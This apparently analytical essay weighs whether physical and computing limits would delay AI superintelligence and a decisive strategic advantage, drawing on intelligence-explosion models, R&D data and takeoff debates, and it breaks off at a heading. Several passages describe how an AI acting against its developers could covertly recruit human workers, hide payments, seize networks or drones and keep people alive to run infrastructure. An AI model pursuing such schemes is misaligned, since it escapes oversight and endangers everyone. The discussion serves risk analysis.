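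Davidson and Houlden think that if AI research were fully automated, there is about a 60% chance that software progress alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Even so, their forecast leaves only about a 40% chance of no such speed-up, and the sceptics need that outcome to be nearly certain.

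### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AIs that do AI research would have to test their ideas, and the tests use a great deal of computing power. If a million of these AIs share the chips that a thousand people used before, most of them may spend their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, thinking and computing power are substitutes, so a larger workforce can get by with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can add. At σ = 0, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important and the amount of computing power stays fixed. Total research effort then grows as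 follows:

| Number of AI researchers | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as many | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite workforce could only double the research effort, and the loop would fizzle out.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute computing for labor will buy much more computing per employee. The companies did so, and the resulting estimate was 2.58. On this evidence, a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

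But the experiments that matter may have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead of how much computing it buys. Computing became cheaper, but the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with more staff. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

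The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job postings. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. The exact fraction doesn't affect their estimates, but a change in it over the decade would. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

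Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs cheaper and faster, so today's obstacle could shrink as the loop proceeds. This reply holds if small experiments are informative enough, but not if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because the algorithms that let a company run larger experiments also let it train larger models. AI might still reduce the obstacle if it were better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

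A shortage of computing power could weaken the loop in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others in which algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 a year for the largest. If the best new algorithms help only when there is more computing power to use them, progress would slow once a company stopped adding chips. But researchers may have favoured algorithms that need more computing power because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

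### How much does AI speed up AI research today?

Until recently the feedback loop was so weak that researchers could study it only through theoretical models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures about their own use of AI. All the figures below are self-reported.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
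| Anthropic staff's estimate of how much AI raises their productivity | About 4 times |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that its Claude models "lead" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI to write code | 100 times higher after six months, as of July 2026 |
| AI spending per day by the median OpenAI researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

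Cunningham and colleagues report the first, second and fourth of these figures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes the OpenAI chart behind the last one and guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. The share that Claude leads comes from an index Anthropic published in September 2026. The company divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each one. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has not published its task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

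These figures show that AI companies rely on AI far more than they did a year earlier, but not that research is going faster by the same factor. An engineer who adds eight times as much code may be adding longer or less important code, and spending on AI measures research input rather than output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) provides a somewhat better measure by comparing the decisions that AI and human researchers make about what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

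#### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into a test. They measure AI ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress sustains itself if

(returns to research) × (gain in research productivity per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and scores. The second term, which is how much more productive each extra point on the index makes AI research, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

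To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain over those 16 points. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

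This conclusion depends heavily on the first term. If algorithms improve tenfold a year (the highest estimate) and research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The average over 16 points may also hide a rising trend, since recent models have probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones did. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the same authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

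#### Has progress accelerated?

A strong feedback loop should eventually make models improve faster. By September 2026 it hadn't clearly done so. In Epoch AI's data from that month, the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's score was close to that trend. METR's November report on Anthropic, discussed above, does suggest faster progress, at a pace very roughly double that of earlier years.

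A steady trend is weaker evidence against the loop than it may appear. Progress would slow as ideas get harder to find if nothing offset this, and AI's help may be offsetting it. OpenAI's spending on AI for its researchers also rose most steeply in July and August 2026, too late to affect many released models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about steady trends using the number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement leads to, much as epidemiologists use the number of new infections that each case causes. If that number is above one, the process amplifies itself, but the early rounds can look like ordinary progress. More money and more chips can also produce fast progress without any amplification.

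METR tested what AI can do without help on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026 that people had already optimised heavily. The models made only small contributions.

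Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the lower branches and then stops because it can't reach any higher. On this view, an AI system can cause a burst of progress in a neglected area but add little in one that experts have worked on for years. A long acceleration would require each new system to make advances that the last one couldn't, and enough of them to build a still more capable system.

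### Why researchers disagree

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

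Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers explained the difference by saying they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, while academics risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they raised the subject. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate.

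Only some of the interviewees' doubts support a long gap. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Like the other missing skills discussed earlier, that is a reason to expect human-level AI later rather than a longer gap after it. Limits on computing power, raised in 11 interviews, and a shortage of data, raised in five, could still apply after human-level AI arrives.

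The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 20 participants with a clear view also expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use. If they are right, public benchmarks might not show when AI progress starts to accelerate.

### What the loop means for the length of the gap

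If r is well above 1 and computing power isn't a bottleneck, the gap lasts a few years, and the sceptics' estimate of extinction risk needs other grounds. By the calculation above, that estimate implies at most a 0.44% chance of a decisive advantage by 2100 if 30% of advantages end in catastrophe. A 5% chance of an explosion, with a one in five chance that it leads to such an advantage, already gives 1%. Even forecasters who expect slow change give an acceleration some chance. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave a median 8% chance, and experts 20%, that the growth of effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029.

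An explosion could also be narrow. AI may improve quickly at designing algorithms, writing code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the result, but only slowly at negotiation or military planning. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. If the explosion is narrow, the gap could outlast it, though not necessarily by much, because a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most where feedback is scarce.

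A loop too weak to explode may still close the gap within decades. The table of doublings assumed that the number of chips stays the same, but it is currently far from doing so. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If AI researchers get their share of such growth, software efficiency in the simple model eventually grows at

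r / (1 − r) × (growth rate of computing power)

for any r below 1. At r = 0.5, the two rates are equal. Suppose the growth of computing power slows so much that it doubles only once every five years. Software efficiency then also doubles every five years, and over 50 years each grows about a thousandfold. Together they provide a millionfold increase in effective computing power, about as much as the software gain that Greenblatt associated with superintelligent researchers. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, AI would reach that point around 2085 without any explosion.

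The gain is smaller if experiments limit how fast the AI researchers can work, so that research effort grows only as fast as computing power. At r = 0.5, software efficiency would then double every ten years, and the combined gain over 50 years would be about 33,000-fold. That might fall short of superintelligence, but AI would still be far stronger than in 2035.

AI could also work on hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe slower loops in which AI improves chip design as well as software, and eventually the whole process of making chips. These loops could accelerate even if the software loop never does.

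Weak returns to research are therefore not enough to keep the gap open for centuries. With no new chips after 2035 and r = 0.5, software efficiency would double only six times by 2100, a 64-fold gain, and the gap might well remain open. But this depends on the supply of computing power hardly growing for 65 years, even though AI at least as capable as people could help design the chips, build the factories and earn the money to pay for them.

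## How far would the physical world hold back a superintelligent system?

The physical version of the gap argument relies on delays that thinking harder can't shorten. The more the work of becoming powerful consists of waiting, the longer these delays would hold back a superintelligent system.

Suppose experiments that nobody can shorten take up 20% of a project's time, and thinking takes up the rest. The experiments limit the speed-up just as AI's missing skills did in the earlier example, so even if AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as people, the project goes only about five times faster. In general, if a share f of the time is fixed and everything else goes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

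1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

| Share of time that is fixed | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Most of the time needed to develop a drug looks fixed. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), making a new molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, clinical trials take years and long-term observation takes decades. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer. If a drug needed three years of thinking and seven years of tests, instant thinking would cut the total from ten years to seven, making the project only 1.4 times faster. Cutting the tests to one year without speeding up the thinking would reduce the total to four years. Doing both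 would make the project ten times faster.

A lot therefore depends on whether the length of clinical trials is really fixed. Trials are long partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a large study can detect an effect that small. Trials can show sooner that a very effective drug works, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. A system that had better ideas for drugs could therefore shorten the trials as well as the time spent coming up with the drugs.

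### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists say that an input has low marginal returns when more of it barely raises output. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring pilots. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), applies the idea to intelligence, asking how much it helps to be smarter when something else is in short supply. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five limits:

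- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, which limits prediction in the way described earlier for the weather.
- **People.** Laws, habits and institutions change slowly.
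- **Physical laws.** Computation, for example, needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit erased.

Amodei accepts all of these limits and still expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling people or laboratory robots to carry them out.

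His forecast starts from the claim that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Luuk gives a contrasting example from physics. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, because somebody first had to build a powerful enough accelerator. The returns to intelligence therefore probably differ a great deal between fields, depending on whether progress is held up by a lack of ideas or of equipment.

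Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. Twenty three-month experiments run one after another take five years, however clever the experimenter. But 10,000 such series could run in parallel and finish in the same five years. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the important discoveries don't depend on one another, and he is even open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

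Amodei says himself that these figures are guesses, and his company sells AI. The figures could also be too low. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for the whole period. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will dominate.

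Amodei also expects those limits to loosen. AI might find ways to learn from cell cultures what now takes live animals, or build the bigger accelerator. And the limits that people impose, such as regulatory approval for drug trials, constrain only a system that respects them, which a system trying to seize power wouldn't. Amodei does not treat the physical limits as protection, either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that this same level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him.

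### Luuk's model of slow experiments

Luuk finds the delays more reassuring, at least about the risk of a takeoff that lasts days or weeks. He models science as a search through a pool of hypotheses that a researcher tests one at a time. Confirming a productive hypothesis increases the researcher's abilities and can make further hypotheses testable, while testing any other hypothesis wastes time.

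Intelligence in this model is a single number, β, the chance that the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. Let q be the share of hypotheses that are productive. (Luuk calls it r, but it has nothing to do with the returns to research.) The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is then β + (1 − β)q. Because a test takes equally long whoever chose it, the more intelligent researcher finds productive hypotheses faster by a factor of

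[β_high + (1 − β_high)q] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)q].

If β is 0.9 for a superintelligent system and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and one hypothesis in ten is productive, the system picks a productive one 91% of the time and the researcher 19%, which makes the system about 4.8 times faster. This advantage would vanish if every hypothesis were productive, because random choice would do just as well. As productive hypotheses become rarer, lucky guesses succeed less often and the factor approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is its upper limit however hard the problem is.

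Luuk then ran 3,000 simulations, with five levels of intelligence in six scenarios. Each scenario contains 100 real hypotheses, some of which can't be tested until the researcher has confirmed others. Most scenarios also contain worthless hypotheses. The table gives the average time until the researcher has made every gain it can reach.

| Scenario | Time per test | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Superintelligent system's advantage |
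|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no worthless hypotheses | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| 70% already known, three worthless for each real one | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, 10% known, nine worthless for each real one | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Physical, 10% known, nine worthless for each real one | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |

In the other two scenarios, compulsory waits for authorisation reduced the superintelligent system's advantage.

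Even a perfect chooser needs 902 units of time in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes that the speed of experiments sets a minimum time that no intelligence can reduce. In the first two rows, the superintelligent system takes almost the same time, and its advantage grows only because worthless hypotheses slow the ordinary researcher down. He sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because intelligence brings a large advantage only on hard problems, and in the physical world the tests that solve hard problems are slow.

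### How much the model can show

Most of the difference between 902 and 9.4 comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. The simulations show what follows if tests are slow and stay slow, but not how slow real tests would be for a superintelligent system.

The ceiling of 9 also depends on a choice of inputs, because it is one value of β divided by another and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If ordinary researchers picked the best hypothesis 1% of the time instead of 10%, the ceiling would be 90. Luuk included a nearly random researcher with a β of 0.0009, and the superintelligent system beat it by a factor of 82 in the physical scenario. The history of CRISPR suggests that human β can be very low for the most important discoveries, since almost nobody picked that hypothesis for 25 years.

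In the model, researchers cannot improve the tests themselves. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, but replies that someone must first develop and check the instrument, which also takes time. But that work only has to be done once. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent system needs about ten tests, which take roughly 1,000 units of time. If it used three extra tests to develop a method that made the other ten run ten times faster, it would finish in about 400.

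The system also can't think of a hypothesis that wasn't in the pool at the start. A scientist who finds a different route to the goal may skip most of the tests on the original one, and the ceiling doesn't apply to that advantage. The system can't become more intelligent during a run either. Luuk argues that his links between hypotheses capture self-improvement on a small scale, because one discovery can open up many others, but β stays the same throughout, so what the system learns never makes it better at choosing.

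Luuk's researchers test one hypothesis at a time. With enough laboratories, they could test many at once. This would speed up everyone's research, but it would most help researchers who are poor at choosing hypotheses. In the example with one productive hypothesis in ten, an ordinary researcher who ran 20 independently chosen tests at once would find at least one productive hypothesis more than 98% of the time. People own nearly all the world's laboratories, so parallel testing favours the defenders until an AI system gets control of some.

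There is little evidence to settle how long the unavoidable steps would take. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the narrower question of whether AI research could accelerate itself, and even there it reports no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would slow progress. It does suggest that fields such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier and costlier feedback from the real world.

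### Absolute speed and relative advantage

Domination depends on how the two sides compare, so a delay that affects both doesn't by itself protect the weaker one. In Luuk's physical scenario, the superintelligent system is 8.9 times faster than the ordinary researcher, a slightly larger advantage than in the digital scenario. If each physical test took a year, the system would finish in about ten years and the researcher in about 88.

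Ten years is longer than the takeoffs of days or weeks that Luuk argues against, and people could use that time to notice what was happening and respond, but it is still short compared with the gap that a very low estimate of extinction risk requires. If the superintelligent system needed only ten tests, each would have to last about six and a half years to fill the 65 years from 2035 to 2100. This is only an illustration, because the number of tests comes from an artificial search problem.

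Slow experiments leave most of AI's advantage over unaided people in place, but they shrink its advantage over a rival AI system that is nearly as good. In the example where 20% of the time is fixed, a system that thinks 100 times faster than people speeds a project up 4.8 times, and one that thinks 1,000 times faster speeds it up 5.0 times. The second system thinks ten times as fast as the first but finishes only about 4% sooner. Similarly, in Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser was only 2% to 12% faster than one with a β of 0.9. These results support the premise that no system gains a decisive advantage, provided that people have such a rival system and it works for them.

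### Robots and factories

The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics relied partly on robots lagging behind software. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the lag would be short once AI can do all the work a person can do remotely. Machines under human remote control have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they now perform surgery. Their hardware was good enough for this work, but each machine needed a human operator. An AI system that could do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to take over as the operator.

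Today's robots are far from this, although they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* describes the opposing view that robots with human-like abilities may be much harder to build than people expect, and even harder to introduce into society safely. If so, AI could match people at cognitive work many years before it could match them at physical work such as an electrician's.

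Robots that could do all physical work could also build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast they would multiply. American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that output became new buildings and machines, the total would double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this, and practical obstacles could lengthen it, so the paper's estimate for the first doubling is "a few years". Later doublings would be faster as manufacturers gained experience. The paper uses animals as a guide to the fastest possible rate, since a rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days.

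Binder reaches a similar answer from more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate how fast these industries could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested its output. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

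The start would be slower, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

#### Objections to rapid industrial growth

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) answers earlier forecasts of this kind. It accepts that AI will greatly speed up science, but doubts that the world economy will ever sustain growth of 30% a year. Three of its objections bear on robots and factories:

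- Each additional machine may add less than the one before, and even slightly diminishing returns eventually end explosive growth.
- New ideas are getting harder to find. By one estimate, the productivity of American research halves every 13 years.
- Somebody has to want the output. People who have eaten enough pizza stop buying it, however cheaply a factory can make it.

The objection about ideas doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology. The objection about demand is a good reason to doubt forecasts of economic growth, but a government or an AI system that wants weapons and factories for itself doesn't need customers. Diminishing returns are a more serious problem, because a shortage of one essential input could slow everything else. *The Industrial Explosion* concedes that a single type of equipment could cause such a slowdown if it stayed slow to produce and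 had no substitute. Binder doubts that raw materials would be the obstacle, since mining is only about 1% of output. A switch from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

History supports the critics in one respect, which a sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out: American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for more than a century, through several technological revolutions. But each of those revolutions left industry dependent on human workers, whose numbers grow slowly, so the record is weaker evidence about an economy that can manufacture its own workforce.

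Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035 and robots need another ten years to catch up. If industrial output then doubles every two years, it will be about 1,000 times larger by 2065. If it doubles every five years, it will reach that size around 2095. At the historical average for the world economy, about 3.5% a year, it would be less than seven times larger by 2100. Physical limits could hold back industrial growth until the end of the century, but only if robots arrive very late or output grows much more slowly than in the first two cases.

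A country or an AI system wouldn't need a thousandfold increase to dominate. A country with a tenth of the world's industry whose output doubled every two years would outproduce everyone else combined after about seven years, if the others kept growing at 3.5% a year. The others would have good reason to build robots too, but if output doubles every year, as Binder calculates, a two-year head start means four times the production.

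### Working through people

An AI system could direct human workers long before it had robots. Amodei compares AI directing experiments to a professor who tells graduate students what to do. Forethought's researchers treat human labour under AI direction as the first phase of industrial growth. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI direction could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The estimate is based partly on how far the best workers and firms already outperform the average.

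An AI system acting against its developers could get people to work for it by paying them with money it had earned or stolen, or by persuading them. AI beat professional canvassers at persuasion in the experiments described earlier. The people working for the system wouldn't need to know what they were working on. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers, more than 100,000 of them, didn't know they were building an atomic bomb.

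A government funded that project and protected it with secrecy laws. An AI system would have to hide its payments, stop its suppliers from sharing what they knew, and keep operating after the first employee went to the police. Luuk also points out that persuading people is of little use unless they control something important. Needing human help makes a secret project slower and much easier to detect, but it does less to slow a system that works openly for a government or company and gradually gains influence over it.

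An AI system's dependence on people may delay extinction longer than it delays a loss of control. Until robots can run power stations and repair data centres, a system that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. It could avoid this by taking control and keeping people alive to do that work.

### Purely digital domains

Physical limits matter least for tasks that don't require building anything. Software tests run at computer speed, and a system can run many at once. If a digital test took one minute, the superintelligent system in Luuk's digital scenario would finish in about ten minutes and the ordinary researcher in an hour and a half. Luuk accepts that digital tasks are the main exception to his argument. His examples include breaking into networks, exploiting software flaws and manipulating financial systems.

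An AI system that succeeded in these domains could gain money, computing power and secret information. It could also gain control of physical equipment, since computers run power grids, factories and many weapons. A system that took over existing drones would not need to spend years building a drone factory.

Luuk replies that even a superintelligent system might not find a way in. It would have to discover a flaw that leads to something important, get the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone stopped it. Whether it could depends on how people have built each system it attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws at digital speed, and they can disconnect a machine altogether. These are reasons to think a digital takeover might fail, but they don't imply that a successful one would be slow.

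## Does a slow takeoff prevent a decisive advantage?

Physical delays protect people best when those people have their own AI that is nearly as capable as the system working against them. They probably will have it if takeoff is slow, because each new system would be only a little better than those already in use, and a rival a few months behind would soon have something similar. Superintelligence could then arrive this century without any system getting far enough ahead to dominate the world.

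### How fast is "slow"?

Bostrom's 2014 book calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, which Kokotajlo quotes on an AI Impacts page. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

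An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At its historical average rate, the world economy takes 20 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest growth in history, followed by even faster growth, and Bostrom would probably call it moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics gave only a 2% chance of growth above 15% in any year up to 2070, so they think even this "slow" takeoff is very unlikely by then. Evidence for a slow takeoff thus doesn't support a gap of centuries.

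Kokotajlo also looked for times when growth sped up more abruptly than Christiano's definition allows. He found two: one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, and one between 4000 and 3000 BC. The records are sparse, but a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would fit the pattern of the past 5,000 years.

A slow takeoff could still surprise people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong discussion, considers AI that can replace people in any job and whose output triples every year while human output stays at 100.

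| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 104 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in a single year, so this takeoff only barely counts as slow. Yet AI produces about a tenth as much as people do in year 3 and three times as much as people do in year 6. A government that waited for clear signs in the economic statistics would have two or three years to act.

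Tom Davidson forecast a similar timetable in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. The post describes this progress as continuous but dangerously steep, like the side of Mount Everest.

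### Why a slow takeoff might protect people

Even a few years could matter a great deal if people used them well. Scott Alexander makes this case in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He argues that an AI that could kill everyone would have to invent superweapons by itself, in secret, while people tried to stop it. Not even Einstein could have done that, so Alexander expects many generations of AI that are as clever as human geniuses but not yet that dangerous. He imagines the first of them in the 2030s and the dangerous kind in the 2040s.

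Millions of these intermediate systems could work on alignment, or researchers could learn what goes wrong from their failures, which could also frighten governments into slowing down. The systems could also help block particular kinds of attack. Suppose that in 2050 some AI systems discover a way to make a known virus far deadlier. People could set millions of systems to work on vaccines, so that the population would already be protected when an AI was first both able and willing to use the virus.

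An AI system in 2050 would therefore have to defeat the civilisation of 2050, including its other AI systems. The defending systems would also work under much better conditions, with as much computing power as people could give them, access to laboratories, and no need to hide.

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett described a future in which governments also use the warning time. In his scenario, no jump in AI progress is much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so researchers know roughly what the next systems will be able to do. Before any system could take over, politicians pass laws that let governments monitor computing power and software. AI companies spend billions of dollars on safety because they have to pass audits, and people hand important management jobs to AI only once they are comfortable with it.

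Barnett and Alexander both find gradual progress reassuring, but neither concluded that the risk was negligible. Barnett put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and kills everyone in the single digits, and Alexander put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 33%. Both estimates are many times higher than the sceptics' 0.12%, although the periods and outcomes differ.

Alexander's vaccine example also shows where the defence could fail. A million AI systems may design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to manufacture billions of doses and give them to everyone, while a virus spreads by itself. Defenders would need to know about the threat early enough to finish this slow physical work, and they would have to guess which of many possible threats to prepare for.

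### How large a lead is enough?

If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast as usual, a company with a six-month lead has technology that the world would ordinarily take another five years to develop. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this kind of calculation to argue that a slow takeoff may not prevent domination. He assumed, following Christiano's description, that the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster.

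Kokotajlo thinks a lead equal to about 30 years of progress at the ordinary pace would be enough for a decisive advantage. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the combined armies of 1910. He says he is not a historian but is fairly confident about this.

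| Speed of progress compared with the industrial era | What a six-month lead is worth | Lead needed to be 30 ordinary years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 3 years |
| 30 times | 15 years | 1 year |
| 60 times | 30 years | 6 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | about 16 weeks |

At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress, far short of his threshold. (Kokotajlo writes that six months could be worth 15 to 150 years, but speeds of 10 to 100 times the usual would make it worth only 5 to 50 years.) To reach the threshold, a company would need a much longer lead or much faster progress.

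The 30-year threshold may also be too low for a world with nuclear weapons. A modern air force could easily shoot down planes from 30 years ago, but missiles from that time could still destroy its country's cities. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to find and disable nearly all of its weapons, or intercept them, and a general lead in technology doesn't guarantee either.

#### How a company could stay ahead

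Kokotajlo argues that a single project could gain a decisive advantage without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which a common objection says no project can do. The leading company can use everything that others publish and keep its own discoveries secret, so it knows more than any one rival. Spies and leaks would narrow its lead, but he sees no reason for spying to speed up as much as research does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. The company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors already let AI companies lose money for years.

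Rivals could form a coalition and share their research with each other but not with the leader. Kokotajlo expects this to be hard because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people who talk face to face, though that matters less if AI does most of the research. He also points out that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive advantage.

He estimated at least a 30% chance that some AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future. But a few months later, he found a serious mistake in the argument.

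#### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

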